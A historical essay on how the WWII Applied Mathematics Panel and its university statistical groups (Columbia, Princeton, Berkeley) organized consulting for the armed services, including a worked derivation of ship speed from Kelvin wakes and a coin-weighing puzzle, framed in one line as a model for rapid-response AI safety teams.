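# How the Applied Mathematics Panel organized wartime statistical consulting, and what it suggests for rapid-response AI safety research

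## How American mathematicians were brought into war research

The Applied Mathematics Panel was a civilian office of the United States government during the Second World War. From the end of 1942 until 1946, it paid groups of university mathematicians and statisticians to answer questions from the Army, the Navy and other war laboratories. The questions ranged from how to aim a spread of torpedoes at a Japanese warship to how an inspector should sample a batch of munitions. Warren Weaver, a former mathematics professor who directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences program, led the Panel. According to *Improbable Warriors* (Williams, 2003), the Panel had taken on 194 studies by the end of the war, almost half of them at the direct request of the Army or Navy, and several hundred mathematicians at eleven universities had worked on its problems. Standing teams that now take up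 urgent questions about AI safety have a similar task, since their academically trained specialists must quickly answer other people's questions for a client who will act on the answer.

The Panel was a late addition to a system that engineers, physicists and chemists had built without mathematicians. Most of the rules it worked under came from that system.

### The NDRC and the OSRD

When war broke out in Europe in 1939, the United States had no agency that could put university scientists to work on weapons in general. The services had laboratories, but these risked being overwhelmed by routine testing, and the offices that bought weapons also controlled the research. The National Academy of Sciences had a duty to advise the government on request, and its National Research Council had done useful work in the First World War, but the Council had almost no funds and its committees moved slowly.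 *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the official history of the wartime research agency, gives these problems as the reason for creating a new organization. Aviation was the exception, because a government committee funded by Congress ran laboratories and placed a few university contracts. The heads of the Army and Navy air forces sat on that committee.

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, chaired that aviation committee and wanted a similar committee for every other field of warfare. President Roosevelt approved the idea when Bush met him early in June 1940, while German armies were advancing through France. The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) was formally established on June 27. Its eight members were Bush; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology;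 Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy; Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology; the Commissioner of Patents; and one officer each from the Army and the Navy.

Bush thought research inside the services was slow and second-rate, and that the officers who ran it had little feeling for science. *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II* (Kjeldsen, 2003) describes his remedy, which was to keep scientists as civilians. They worked under contract to the agency in their own universities and industrial laboratories, and no officer commanded them. Bush also wanted scientists to learn what the services needed and make their own proposals instead of waiting for requests, because officers could not ask for a device they did not know was possible.

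Kjeldsen, drawing on the historian Eric Rau, writes that Bush also wanted to protect civilian research institutions from government interference after the war. But this protection put distance between the people who developed a weapon and the people who would use it, and it later made Bush reluctant to send scientists to military commands as operations analysts.

The NDRC could fund research, but its remit excluded military medicine and the engineering that turns a prototype into a product. Roosevelt therefore created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) on June 28, 1941, with Bush as Director and funding from Congress rather than the President's emergency funds. Under Conant, the NDRC became part of the OSRD and recommended contracts to Bush instead of placing them on its own authority. Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $39.6 million in the second and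 $142.5 million in the third.

### How a contract worked

The final report of the National Defense Research Committee (1946) lists the stages a project went through. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) provides much of the detail on how the process worked.

1. A request came from the Army, the Navy or an allied government, or someone within the NDRC had an idea. The division or panel responsible for the field drafted a proposal, with a plan of work, a likely contractor, a cost and a duration.
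2. The members of the NDRC reviewed the proposals and voted on them at weekly meetings.
3. The Director of the OSRD approved the proposal or sent it back. A division could take an urgent case straight to Bush, who could authorize it on the spot.
4. The OSRD's executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, handled the business side: vouchers, materials, security clearances, legal questions and patents. The division or panel supervised the science.

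The NDRC could review a project within a week, and the OSRD could then issue a letter of intent. Most contractors started work on the basis of that letter, weeks or months before the contract was signed. Contracts typically ran for about six months, and both sides understood that the OSRD would extend them if the work was going well.

In a short clause describing the work, the contractor agreed to study a given problem and report the findings by a certain date. Stewart, in his administrative history of the agency, wrote that the drafters had deliberately left out the method. The government was in effect buying a period of research by competent people, who would decide how to do it. This suited laboratory science, where nobody knows at the start which approach will work. It perhaps suited statistical consulting even better, since nobody could list in advance the questions that would come up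 over the next six months.

The OSRD paid universities under a rule of "no gain, no loss". It covered their direct costs and at first added 50 percent of the wage bill for overhead, but later reduced that rate for institutions with many contracts. When its accountants reviewed the largest contractors after the war, they found that the OSRD had paid about half of them too much for overhead, about 10 percent too little, and the remaining 40 percent roughly the right amount.

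Patents caused more trouble, because several companies refused to sign the first version of the contract, which let the NDRC decide who would own any invention. The compromise gave most industrial firms the first right to a patent and the government a free license for military use. At the big university laboratories, where the government paid for much of the equipment, the government was still presumed to own any invention. Stewart's office handled these matters, so research groups could mostly ignore them.

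The NDRC put speed first when choosing contractors. It looked for institutions that already had the people and facilities, even though its leaders foresaw complaints that the money would go to a few places. Ten states ended up receiving about 90 percent of the spending.

Gross and Sampat rely heavily on Stewart, who ran the business office he describes, and on the recollections of Bush and Conant. All three men had reason to remember the administration as running smoothly. Gross and Sampat caution that there was "not one model but rather many", because individual research programs adapted the general rules to fit their problems. The official procedure is well documented, but we need a particular group's own history to know how quickly and freely it worked.

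### Why mathematics came late

No mathematician sat on the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), and none of its five original divisions covered mathematics. In the summer of 1940 Conant wrote to fifty institutions with strong research facilities to ask what they could offer. According to Baxter, the fields Conant named were physics, chemistry, metallurgy, and civil, electrical and mechanical engineering. Weaver wrote in his foreword to the NDRC's final report that the committee had been at work for more than a year before anyone recognized the need for a separate mathematical division.

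Even so, many of the NDRC's divisions had set up small mathematical groups of their own, and the services employed other mathematicians directly. But no one in the country could see all of this work at once and move people to where they were needed most.

The mathematicians' professional bodies had offered to help from the start, but their early efforts did not bring mathematics into the OSRD. Parshall (2022), in *The American Mathematical Society and Applied Mathematics*, dates the first push to 1939, when Griffith Evans of Berkeley, then president of the American Mathematical Society, called for a joint War Preparedness Committee with the Mathematical Association of America, which was more concerned with teaching. The two societies appointed the committee, whose members included John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener. It presented the *Report of the War Preparedness Committee of the American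 Mathematical Society* (1940) at a meeting in Hanover. Marston Morse, who followed Evans as president, gave a further account after a meeting in Chicago, in *Report of the War Preparedness Committee of the American Mathematical Society* (Morse, 1941).

In March 1942 Morse and Marshall Stone of Harvard went over the heads of the divisions and gave Bush, Conant and Jewett a memorandum entitled *Mathematics at War*. This led to a Joint Committee of Mathematics, chaired by Morse, under the National Academy and the National Research Council. It was an advisory committee attached to the bodies that Bush had bypassed in 1940, and the leaders of the OSRD seem to have expected little of it. Ward Davidson, who met its members on the NDRC's behalf, reported to Conant that he could not bridge the gap between an engineer's outlook and a pure mathematician's, and could not picture how practical problems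 would fare in such an abstract atmosphere.

Compton was blunter when he wrote to Weaver in October 1942 to ask him to lead a new mathematical panel. He said Morse's committee had not been effective, and he thought this was because it was "too 'pure'". The NDRC's leaders had not discussed the appointment with the American Mathematical Society or the Joint Committee.

The quarrel reached the press a year later, in November 1943, when *Time* magazine quoted the science writer George Gray as saying that a shortage of first-rate mathematicians had handicapped the country. Morse wrote back angrily that the real deficiency was "the failure of the civilian authorities to use mathematics at an early time", with enough mathematicians and in the proper way.

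Morse was right about the timing, and Weaver all but concedes this in his foreword. Compton's complaint is harder to judge. The Joint Committee was only about six months old when he dismissed it, and it had no money for contracts. The evidence that its members were too abstract comes from the administrators who preferred someone else. The prejudice between pure and applied mathematicians was real, though. William Prager, an applied mathematician, recalled in 1972 that pure mathematicians before the war had tended to regard applied work as a refuge for people who found pure mathematics too hard. Abrams, in *World War I and the National Academy of Sciences*, describes American mathematicians who had already worried before, during and after the First World War that their profession defined itself apart from the uses of mathematics.

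Parshall thinks that historians have overstated the Society's focus on pure mathematics. Since 1923 it had sponsored a yearly lecture on mathematics and its applications, and two members of the original NDRC had given it, Tolman in 1932 and Bush in 1936. In the 1930s roughly a tenth of the talks at its annual meetings dealt with applied subjects, more of them in probability and statistics than in engineering. In 1930 the Society planned a journal of applied mathematics, with Weaver on the six-man planning committee, but the Depression ended the project. This evidence does not prove that Morse's committee could have run a research service, but it makes it hard to believe that the leaders of the OSRD passed over the Society because they knew nothing of its applied work.

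The mathematical societies were also concerned about money and standing. As Kjeldsen explains, they expected support for each science after the war to depend on its visible wartime contribution, and some of their members feared that applied mathematics would gain at the expense of pure. Having an outsider lead the mathematical war effort added to both worries. Weaver made his leadership easier to accept by choosing Evans and Morse for the committee of eminent mathematicians that met weekly to advise him.

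### The Columbia group and the start of the Panel

Weaver had gained practical experience for the job by running the NDRC's section on fire control, which is the aiming of guns and other weapons at moving targets. Fire control raises many statistical questions, such as how widely shots scatter, how likely a burst is to bring down an aircraft, and how many test firings it takes to show that one gunsight is better than another. In the summer of 1942 Weaver's section needed more statistical help than it had and turned to Columbia University, where the Statistical Research Group (the Columbia group) began work about half a year before the Panel existed.

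The contract system let a section with a problem and a budget contract with a university group without waiting for officials in Washington to decide who should speak for mathematics. While the mathematical societies and the OSRD disagreed over the Joint Committee, university groups of the kind the Panel later depended on were already answering questions.

The Panel came out of a reorganization of the NDRC in December 1942, which replaced the five large divisions with eighteen smaller ones and two panels. Weaver's panel advised the other divisions and carried out formal studies. Any division that needed extensive mathematical, computing or statistical work had to name at least one of its members to the Panel. The divisions kept their own mathematical groups, which the Panel was meant to supplement. The Panel was at first expected to serve the divisions, but direct requests from the services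 grew to about half of the total. Weaver kept his post at the Rockefeller Foundation throughout, and in 1943 he hired Mina Rees, a mathematician from Hunter College in New York, as technical aide and executive assistant to run the central office.

In the 1946 foreword, he wrote that the Panel had started too late for a fully definitive trial of this form of organization.

### Chronology

- **June 27, 1940:** Roosevelt's administration formally creates the NDRC, with Bush as chairman.
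- **1940:** The War Preparedness Committee of the two mathematical societies reports at Hanover.
- **June 28, 1941:** Roosevelt creates the OSRD, and the NDRC becomes part of it.
- **March 1942:** Morse and Stone present *Mathematics at War* to Bush, Conant and Jewett.
- **Summer 1942:** The Columbia group begins work for Weaver's fire control section.
- **October 1942:** Compton asks Weaver to head a mathematical panel.
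- **December 1942:** The NDRC reorganizes, and the Panel comes into being.
- **January 27, 1943:** The advisory committee holds its first meeting.
- **August 1, 1943:** Rees joins the Panel's staff.
- **December 1943:** *Time* prints Morse's reply.
- **April 1946:** The Panel meets for the last time.

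## How a request became a study

One of the first questions the Navy brought to the Panel was what pattern of torpedoes to fire at a Japanese warship for the best chance of a hit. The answer depends on how fast the ship can go and how quickly it can turn while the torpedoes are in the water, and the Navy knew neither. It did have very good photographs of many Japanese ships. According to Williams, mathematicians at New York University (NYU) worked out the ships' speeds from the waves in those photographs.

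A question like this went first to the Panel's central office, where a technical aide prepared it. The advisory committee then examined it, and if the Panel took it up, it became a numbered study assigned to a university group. The fullest account of these stages comes from Mina Rees, who ran the central office. She gave it in interviews in 1983 and 1984, forty years later, but Williams also draws on the diary Rees kept of the committee's meetings at the time.

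### Who could send a request

By the end of the war all nineteen of the NDRC's divisions had asked the Panel for help. Requests could also come from the OSRD itself and, as with other NDRC projects, from the services or from an allied government, which had to go through the OSRD's Liaison Office.

The requests varied a great deal. The Naval Research Laboratory often wanted computations for its fire control experiments. Philip Morse, a physicist who worked with the Navy's antisubmarine operations analysts, sent probability problems about the lethal range of depth charges and about searching for submarines from the air. The questions about bombing alone covered clearing minefields, rutting airfields, dropping poison gas and bombing one aircraft from another. The preface to the statistical volume of the National Defense Research Committee's final report attributes this variety to the different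 interests of the organizations that asked.

### Mina Rees and the technical aides

Weaver found that he could not run the Panel alone while also working for the Rockefeller Foundation. The Panel agreed that it needed someone full-time, and he called Rees. She had written her doctoral thesis at Chicago in pure algebra and had taught at Hunter College for twelve years. She had also sat on the major committees of the American Mathematical Society and knew mathematicians all over the country, in a profession of perhaps 3,000 people. Rees assumed that Weaver called her because of these connections. She started on August 1, 1943, and also served as secretary to the advisory committee.

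When a problem came in from the services, Rees collected the background information the committee would need and usually restated the problem in mathematical terms before the committee saw it. She then looked for people with the right specialty who were free to take it on, so she had to know each mathematician's field and workload.

Restating a problem took judgment, because a small change in a military question could make the mathematics far harder. The preface to the statistical volume gives an example from bombing. When a bombardier aims one bomb at a rectangular target, almost any question about the chance of a hit is easy to answer. When an aircraft drops just three bombs in a row on the same target, very few of these questions can be answered directly from the equations. An aide had to know enough mathematics to notice the difference before the committee promised a client an answer.

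Rees told an interviewer that she lacked the creativity to do research for the Panel, and Weaver wrote much the same about himself. Her work was administrative, but it required a deep knowledge of mathematics.

Rees also tried to prevent duplicated work. Other mathematicians worked in the NDRC's divisions and the services, so two groups could easily have taken on the same problem without knowing it. She kept track of every project that might involve mathematics, especially in the Navy but also in the Army and the rest of the OSRD.

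According to the preface, there was "virtually no duplication" between the Panel's bombing studies and the work of the operations analysts at military commands. The reasons given are that the analysts got data much sooner than the Panel, which relied on them for much of its information, and that the Panel usually had more time and better working conditions, so it could try problems too difficult for an analyst in the field. This is the Panel's own assessment, and in the same preface it admits that there had been some waste.

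A technical aide's work continued after a study began. According to Weaver, the aides also read large numbers of British and American reports, visited the groups under contract, advised on studies, suggested useful contacts and built links between the Panel's people and the services.

### The advisory committee

The committee's formal name was the Committee Advisory to the Scientific Officer, though people in the Panel called it the executive committee. Its weekly meetings apparently fell on Mondays, to judge by the dates of the meetings that Williams cites from March 1943 onward. In his foreword to the final report, Weaver named seven members:

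- Richard Courant, who led the mathematicians at NYU
- Griffith Evans of Berkeley
- Thornton Fry of Bell Telephone Laboratories
- Lawrence Graves of the University of Chicago
- Marston Morse of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton
- Oswald Veblen, also of the Institute for Advanced Study
- Samuel Wilks, the statistician who ran the Princeton group

The committee examined each request first and set the Panel's overall policy. Weaver was formally in charge, but he wrote that he relied heavily on the committee's advice and that it largely determined the Panel's effectiveness.

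The committee included no officers and no one from the NDRC divisions that were supposed to be its main clients. Its members were able to judge whether a problem could be solved and who might solve it, but they relied on the aide's background notes and Weaver's contacts to learn how much the answer mattered to the client. Courant and Wilks also led groups that worked for the Panel. This must have helped the committee see what those groups could take on, but it also gave two of its members an interest in where the work went.

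### Finding a group

The Panel could assign a problem to a group with the right expertise or bring in someone who had it. Hassler Whitney, a Harvard mathematician, joined a Columbia University group working on fire control, and McCleary (2020) describes his involvement as typical of the problems the Panel handled. A group's capacity also mattered. In 1944 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance needed calculations on underwater explosions. Columbia's computing section had expected to do them all on its IBM punched-card machines, but there were too many, so part of the work went to the Mark I, a large automatic calculator that the Navy was leasing at Harvard. Rees was responsible for expanding the Panel's access to such machines, and she assigned projects to the Mark I herself.

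The scientists she picked could refuse a contract, and in the early days she sometimes had trouble persuading them to accept. They valued their freedom to choose their own research, and the Panel was asking them to solve other people's problems.

### Reading a ship's speed from its wake

The torpedo question suited NYU because the mathematicians there already knew the relevant theory. A moving ship leaves a V-shaped wake, and the waves along each arm meet in a row of sharp points called cusps. In 1887 the British physicist Lord Kelvin showed that the spacing of these cusps gives the speed of a ship on a straight course.

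In deep water the formula takes five steps to derive.

1. The wave pattern moves along with the ship. If the ship's speed is V and a wave crest makes an angle θ with the ship's path, the crest must travel at a speed c = V sin θ to keep its place in the pattern.
2. Long waves travel faster than short ones in deep water. A wave of length λ moves at c = √(gλ/2π), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared.
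3. Directly behind the ship the crests lie straight across its path, so θ is 90 degrees and the wavelength there is 2πV²/g. At the cusps the wavelength is two-thirds of this, as *Ship wakes* (2013) notes in its account of Kelvin's pattern. Combining this with the first two steps gives sin²θ = 2/3, so the crests at the cusps make an angle of about 54.7 degrees with the ship's path.
4. Each arm of the V lies at about 19.5 degrees to the path. The crests therefore cross the arm at about 35 degrees, an angle whose sine is 1/√3. This means that the distance d from one cusp to the next, measured along the arm, is √3 times the wavelength.
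5. Putting these together gives d = 4πV²/(√3·g), or V = √(√3·g·d/4π).

If the cusps in a photograph are 166 meters apart, then √3 × 9.81 × 166 is about 2,821, and dividing by 4π gives 224.5. The square root is 15.0 meters per second, or about 29 knots. Starting from the wavelength gives the same result. A spacing of 166 meters means a wavelength of 95.8 meters, and waves of that length travel at 12.2 meters per second. Dividing that speed by the sine of 54.7 degrees gives 15.0 meters per second.

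Because the speed depends on the square root of the spacing, measuring the spacing 10 percent too long makes the calculated speed only about 5 percent too high. The analyst also needs the scale of the photograph to convert the spacing to meters.

The method still works on modern photographs. *Google Earth Physics* (2009) applies the relation from the first step to a satellite image of a Brazilian ferry. It calculates a speed of 31 kilometers per hour from a wavelength of 22 meters and a crest angle of 43 degrees.

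Most of the Navy's photographs showed ships turning, but Kelvin's analysis assumes a straight course, on which a ship makes all its waves while pointing in the same direction. Each part of the wake consists of waves that the ship made some time earlier, and a group of waves in deep water travels at only half the speed of its individual crests. A turning ship makes each of these waves at a different point on a curve, with a different heading, so the spacing of the cusps also depends on how tightly the ship is turning.

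A natural way to extend the theory is to apply Kelvin's rule separately from each earlier position, using the ship's heading at that moment. Williams does not describe the NYU derivation, but she writes that the extension was "rather simply done". The mathematicians then calculated the speeds from the pictures.

A new destroyer made an experimental run off the coast of Maine to test the results, and the theory agreed extremely well with observers' measurements. This judgment comes from a 1980 article by Rees, and Williams repeats it without figures, so we do not know how large the remaining errors were. Rees thought that this and similar successes persuaded the services that mathematics could help them.

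The mathematicians had not yet told the Navy how to fire its torpedoes, but they had supplied a number that any answer needed. The request also shows how much restating could change a question, since the Navy asked about torpedoes and NYU solved a problem about water waves.

### Deciding what was worth doing

William Thomas, a historian of operations research, argues in *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* that Weaver's mathematicians at the Panel chose projects by asking what practical contribution they could make to the war with the time, data and qualified people available. In his account, they did not give priority to problems with elegant solutions.

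The ship-speed problem met this standard very well. The Navy already had the photographs, Kelvin had supplied most of the theory, and the people who knew that theory were at NYU. The standard also allowed answers that were imperfect but much better than nothing. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician consulting for the Army Air Forces, urged the Panel to provide such answers.

Thomas thinks the Panel's members chose projects in the same spirit as they did their mathematical work, by asking how much each use of scarce effort was likely to contribute to the final result. He presents this as his own, somewhat radical interpretation, since the Panel never wrote its standard down as an explicit calculation. It fits what Weaver and Rees said about their work, but without a list of the requests the Panel refused, it is hard to know how consistently the committee applied the standard.

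### Norbert Wiener's predictor

Thomas's example of a project that failed this test is the work of Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush to volunteer his services. He spent the next few years on an antiaircraft predictor, a device that would calculate an enemy aircraft's future position so that gunners could aim there (Najafi and Galison 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Weaver's fire control section paid for the work under a contract but did not renew it because it did not consider the results practical enough.

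Thomas first places the contract under Weaver's fire control work but later refers to the failure of Wiener's work "under the Panel". The first description is accurate. Weaver was already corresponding about the project in March 1942, about nine months before the Panel existed, and the papers are in the files of the NDRC's fire control division. From this case we can therefore learn about Weaver's judgment, which he brought with him to the Panel, but very little about how the advisory committee made decisions.

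The Army needed a system that factories could mass-produce and troops could use as soon as possible. According to *Norbert Wiener* in The New York Review of Books, the Army chose a system from Bell Telephone Laboratories that was simpler and would be ready sooner than the one Wiener had designed with the engineer Julian Bigelow. The Bell system went into service, and Wiener and Bigelow's never saw combat.

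This partly supports Weaver's decision. Neither system could shoot down aircraft reliably until 1944, when the Army received proximity fuses, which set off a shell when it came near an aircraft. With those fuses, the Bell system was good enough. The choice probably made little difference to the war, so the outcome suggests that the Army lost little by doing without Wiener's design, but it does not prove that Weaver judged well.

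The strongest objection to the decision is that its standard counted only practical help in the current war and gave no weight to the long-term value of Wiener's work. His work on the predictor was also the beginning of cybernetics, his theory of control and communication in machines and living things, which became influential after the war. Weaver's section existed to improve the aiming of guns, so it had good reason to ignore that value. But someone who wanted the government to support fundamental mathematics could reasonably see the decision as shortsighted.

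### What the Panel counted

In his foreword, Weaver puts the number of studies at "approximately two hundred", and Williams gives the exact figure as 194. Both say about half came directly from the services.

Rees's diary for August 21, 1944, mentions Study 137. If the Panel numbered its studies in order, it had taken on at least that many in the nineteen months since the committee first met, or between one and two a week. That was a manageable number for a weekly meeting, though the committee also had to consider the requests it turned down, which this count leaves out.

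Weaver divided the studies into four categories, which he said overlapped somewhat.

1. **Classical applied mathematics.** These studies used established theories of mechanics, elasticity, fluids, electricity and heat. Study 137 was one of them. The Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics wanted help designing nozzles for jet motors, and people hoped that rockets could help aircraft take off from carriers. The resulting study analyzed how gas flows through nozzles and in supersonic jets.
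2. **Air warfare.** Mathematicians assessed gunsights and antiaircraft equipment, studied how vulnerable aircraft were to enemy fire and how best to defend them, and analyzed the use of rockets in the air.
3. **Probability and statistics.** This category covered the effectiveness of bombing, naval gunfire and torpedoes, the design of experiments, methods of inspecting samples, and the analysis of data that the services had collected.
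4. **Computing.** The Panel's groups calculated tables and charts, developed numerical methods for particular problems and surveyed the available computing machines.

The statistical category alone covered very different kinds of work. Some of it, such as the methods for inspecting samples, was useful outside the war, and the Panel published it in two books. Many of the smaller studies answered questions so specific that the editors of the final report saw little point in summarizing them.

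The totals also leave out the general advice that the Panel's mathematicians gave in addition to their studies of specific questions. Weaver called this advice "considerably more extensive and significant than was originally anticipated" and thought its importance could hardly be overstated, but his report describes only the formal studies. The statistical volume generally leaves out the work of people who consulted for other agencies, some of which published their own accounts.

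In 1944, for example, Rees went to Pasadena with Courant and his colleague Kurt Friedrichs because the California Institute of Technology was having trouble launching its rockets. Courant and Friedrichs made some suggestions, and the experiments that followed their visit succeeded. Brief advice like this could help a client as much as a formal study, but it did not need a number, a written report or a committee decision. The studies are therefore a poor measure of how much the Panel did, and we know much more about the formal procedure than about the help given outside it.

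## The groups at Columbia, Princeton and Berkeley

The Panel sent its statistical questions mainly to three university groups. All three worked under the OSRD's usual contract, which specified a problem and a date, left the method to the contractor and covered costs but not profit. The contract did not settle who would do the work or what would become of the group after the war, and the universities differed on both. Columbia set up a new office with staff from all over the country. Princeton had a group under a professor who also helped the Panel choose its studies, and Berkeley converted an existing laboratory to war work. McCleary notes that the Panel also employed mathematicians at other sites, including a separate Columbia group on fire control.

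| | Columbia | Princeton | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | W. Allen Wallis, whom Harold Hotelling recommended | Samuel Wilks | Jerzy Neyman |
| **Origin** | New office, set up in 1942 for war work | Group under Wilks, with a branch in New York | Laboratory founded before the war |
| **Staff** | 18 researchers and about 30 computers | Wilks's statisticians at the two sites | One professor, with assistants and graduate students |
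| **Typical problems** | Aircraft guns, fuzes, inspection, materials | Naval questions and bombing | Bombing patterns |
| **Link to the advisory committee** | No member of its own | Wilks was a member | The head of Neyman's department was a member |
| **How it ended** | Closed after the war | Some Navy work moved to a direct Navy contract | The Panel ended the contract, but the laboratory continued |

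### How Weaver found the Columbia group

Weaver went looking for statisticians in 1942 because of two British papers on air combat. Their author, L. B. C. Cunningham, had taught ballistics at an Air Ministry school and now led a small group of mathematicians in the Ministry of Aircraft Production. Older theories of gunnery treated the target as passive, but in Cunningham's theory both sides fire at the same time. According to William Thomas's *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Weaver praised the papers to officers of the Army Air Forces and the Navy until, "in self defense", they suggested that his section write a simpler version.

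That summer Weaver asked Harold Hotelling, a statistician and economist at Columbia, to find people for the job. Hotelling recommended two of his former students, Wallis, who was teaching at Stanford, and Jacob Wolfowitz, who was teaching in New York's public schools. They became the core of the new group. They first interpreted Cunningham's theory, then used it to compare two sets of guns for a fighter.

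Wallis had already been trying to get statisticians into war work. In 1942 he wrote to the government on behalf of several statisticians at Stanford, according to his recollections quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. W. Edwards Deming, then at the Census Bureau and later famous for his work on quality control, sent a four-page reply suggesting a short course to teach engineers and manufacturers how to control quality with statistics. Wallis wrote in 1980 that the resulting program had made a major contribution to the war effort and was still helping American and Japanese industry.

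Wallis then received a telegram asking him to come to New York and help run the Columbia group. He had a bachelor's degree in psychology from Minnesota and had done graduate work in economics at Chicago without finishing his doctorate. *The Statistical Research Group of World War II*, the chapter that gives these details, dates the telegram to the spring of 1942, but Thomas writes that Weaver approached Hotelling in the summer. The invitation can hardly have gone out before Weaver asked for people, so one of the dates is probably a few weeks off.

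### Statisticians and economists

The Columbia group had eighteen researchers. Milton Friedman and George Stigler, who had been graduate students in economics with Wallis at Chicago, both joined him, Friedman in 1943. Both later won Nobel Prizes in economics. The group also included Abraham Wald, who was already on Columbia's faculty, the statisticians Meyer Girshick and Frederick Mosteller, and Leonard Savage, a mathematician who became known for his work on the foundations of probability. Norbert Wiener was a consultant for a time.

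Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* describes this as recruitment through an "old-boy" network. It suited an office that had no time to advertise posts and compare candidates. A recruiter who had studied with someone already knew how that person worked. But the network could only find people its members had met, so it must have missed capable statisticians elsewhere.

Casselman also writes that the group prided itself on what we would now call diversity. Wald, for example, was born in Austria-Hungary in 1902 and grew up speaking Hungarian. He trained as a pure mathematician, began working on mathematical statistics in Vienna in the 1930s, and lost his academic position in Austria because he was Jewish. Wald was at Columbia by the time Weaver needed a group.

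The group relied heavily on economists to advise the Army and Navy on weapons, partly because many universities did not yet have a separate statistics department and the people who taught the subject were scattered among other departments. Wallis described his colleagues at Stanford as teaching statistics "in various departments". Economists also had practice in drawing conclusions from data that did not come from controlled experiments, as was often the case with combat data.

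Friedman's work on metal alloys shows both the use and the danger of this training. The group was studying alloys for aircraft engines, where the metal must withstand stress at high temperatures. Friedman fitted a regression to data on existing alloys, producing a formula that predicted from an alloy's composition how long it would last. He then used the formula to design two new alloys, which it predicted would last several hundred hours. In laboratory tests, they broke within a few hours. Friedman later told the story as a warning about regression with many variables. Such a formula can fit the existing data well and still fail for a new mixture, especially one chosen because its predicted life was long.

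Wallis and Friedman, both economists, had the first idea for what became sequential analysis, a method of testing that lets an inspector stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They doubted that they could work out the mathematics quickly and wanted to give the problem to Wald. Although he was in the same group, they needed permission to approach him because his time was supposedly "too valuable to be wasted".

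### The computers

About 30 young women, most of them mathematics graduates of Hunter College or Vassar College, did the Columbia group's calculations. They were called "computers", and the group had roughly five of them for every three researchers. A formula for the chance of hitting an aircraft was little use to an officer until someone had worked out its value for many ranges, speeds and angles.

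The computers' workload rose and fell with the requests. When there was slack, the group gave them general statistical tables to calculate, and it published some of these in *Techniques of Statistical Analysis* (1948). This was sensible for an office that had to respond quickly, since the group could keep enough staff for busy weeks and still give them useful work in quiet ones.

Lists of the group's famous members include the researchers but not the human computers. Casselman thinks that Mina Rees was the only woman on the research staff, but a biography of Rees from Agnes Scott College confirms that she worked for the Panel itself. If Casselman is otherwise right, the group had no women researchers, although most of its members were women.

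### Working life at Columbia

The problems varied widely. The researchers studied how to mix the ammunition in aircraft machine guns, how to check the quality of rocket fuel, and how to set proximity fuzes so that artillery shells would burst in the air above ground troops. They calculated pursuit curves, the paths that a missile or torpedo follows as it chases a moving target. They also analyzed data on range finders, stored food, clothing tests and the spread of mustard gas.

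Wallis's group saved money where it could. Wallis recalled that one senior member still complained, more than thirty years later, that an administrative assistant had told him to write equations on both sides of the paper. The OSRD's "no gain, no loss" rule meant Columbia had no profit to protect, so the thrift seems to have come from the office itself.

At lunch the researchers set one another puzzles, and Thomas gives one of them. Eleven of twelve coins weigh the same, and the other is either heavier or lighter. Using only a two-pan balance, the solver must find the odd coin in three weighings and say whether it is heavy or light.

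Any of the twelve coins could be the odd one, and it could be heavy or light, so there are 24 possibilities. In each weighing, the left pan can go down, the right pan can go down, or the pans can balance, so three weighings have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of results. This is only just enough to tell 24 possibilities apart, so each weighing has to divide them as evenly as possible.

1. Weigh coins 1, 2, 3 and 4 against 5, 6, 7 and 8. Whatever happens, eight possibilities remain.
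2. If the pans balance, the odd coin is among 9, 10, 11 and 12. Weigh 9, 10 and 11 against 1, 2 and 3, which are now known to be normal.
   - If the pans balance again, the odd coin is 12. Weigh it against coin 1 to see whether it is heavy or light.
   - If they do not, the odd coin is 9, 10 or 11, and the tilt shows whether it is heavy or light. Weigh 9 against 10. If one of them is off in the expected direction, it is the odd coin. If they balance, it is 11.
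3. If coins 1 to 4 went down in the first weighing, either one of them is heavy or one of 5 to 8 is light. Weigh 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6.
   - If the pans balance, 7 or 8 is light. Weigh them against each other.
   - If 1, 2 and 5 go down, either 1 or 2 is heavy or 6 is light. Weigh 1 against 2. The heavier one is odd, and if they balance, it is 6.
   - If 3, 4 and 6 go down, either 3 or 4 is heavy or 5 is light. Weigh 3 against 4 in the same way.
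4. If coins 5 to 8 went down in the first weighing, follow step 3 with "heavy" and "light" exchanged and every tilt reversed.

Thomas sees the same concern in this puzzle as in the group's war work. Weapons tests required ammunition, aircraft and skilled people, so the researchers wanted to learn as much as possible from each one. The puzzle also shows why they had to plan several tests together, since the result of one weighing may mean little until the next is done.

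As Casselman reads Wallis, the group answered its clients' questions and hardly ever advised them on how to use the answers. This must have made the researchers easier for officers to work with, because the officers still made the military decisions. It also gave researchers who noticed a better question less reason to raise it.

Conversable Economist reports that the Columbia group produced hundreds of analyses. The whole Panel took on 194 numbered studies, so many of the Columbia analyses must have been small parts of a study or unnumbered informal answers.

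### How far to trust Wallis's memoir

Most of what people repeat about the Columbia group comes from "The Statistical Research Group, 1942–1945", an article Wallis published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1980. The journal printed it with two very brief comments and a rejoinder from Wallis of little more than a page. Casselman considers the article the best source on how the group operated and "practically the only source".

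Readers have enjoyed it. A contributor to the bulletin of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics remembered finding it inspiring, and Casselman was surprised that such a dry subject could give so much pleasure. Wallis joked that reminiscing about one's own field is usually a sign of senility.

To guard against errors of memory, he described the origin of sequential analysis by reproducing a long letter he had written in 1950. That part of the article is therefore better evidence than the anecdotes he first wrote down in 1980, although even the letter dates from several years after the war.

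Wallis thought nobody had ever assembled a more remarkable team of statisticians, in size or ability. The later careers of Friedman, Stigler, Savage and Wald support his judgment of their talent, but they don't show that the group's answers were unusually useful to its clients. Wallis had run the group, so he was not the right person to judge its usefulness.

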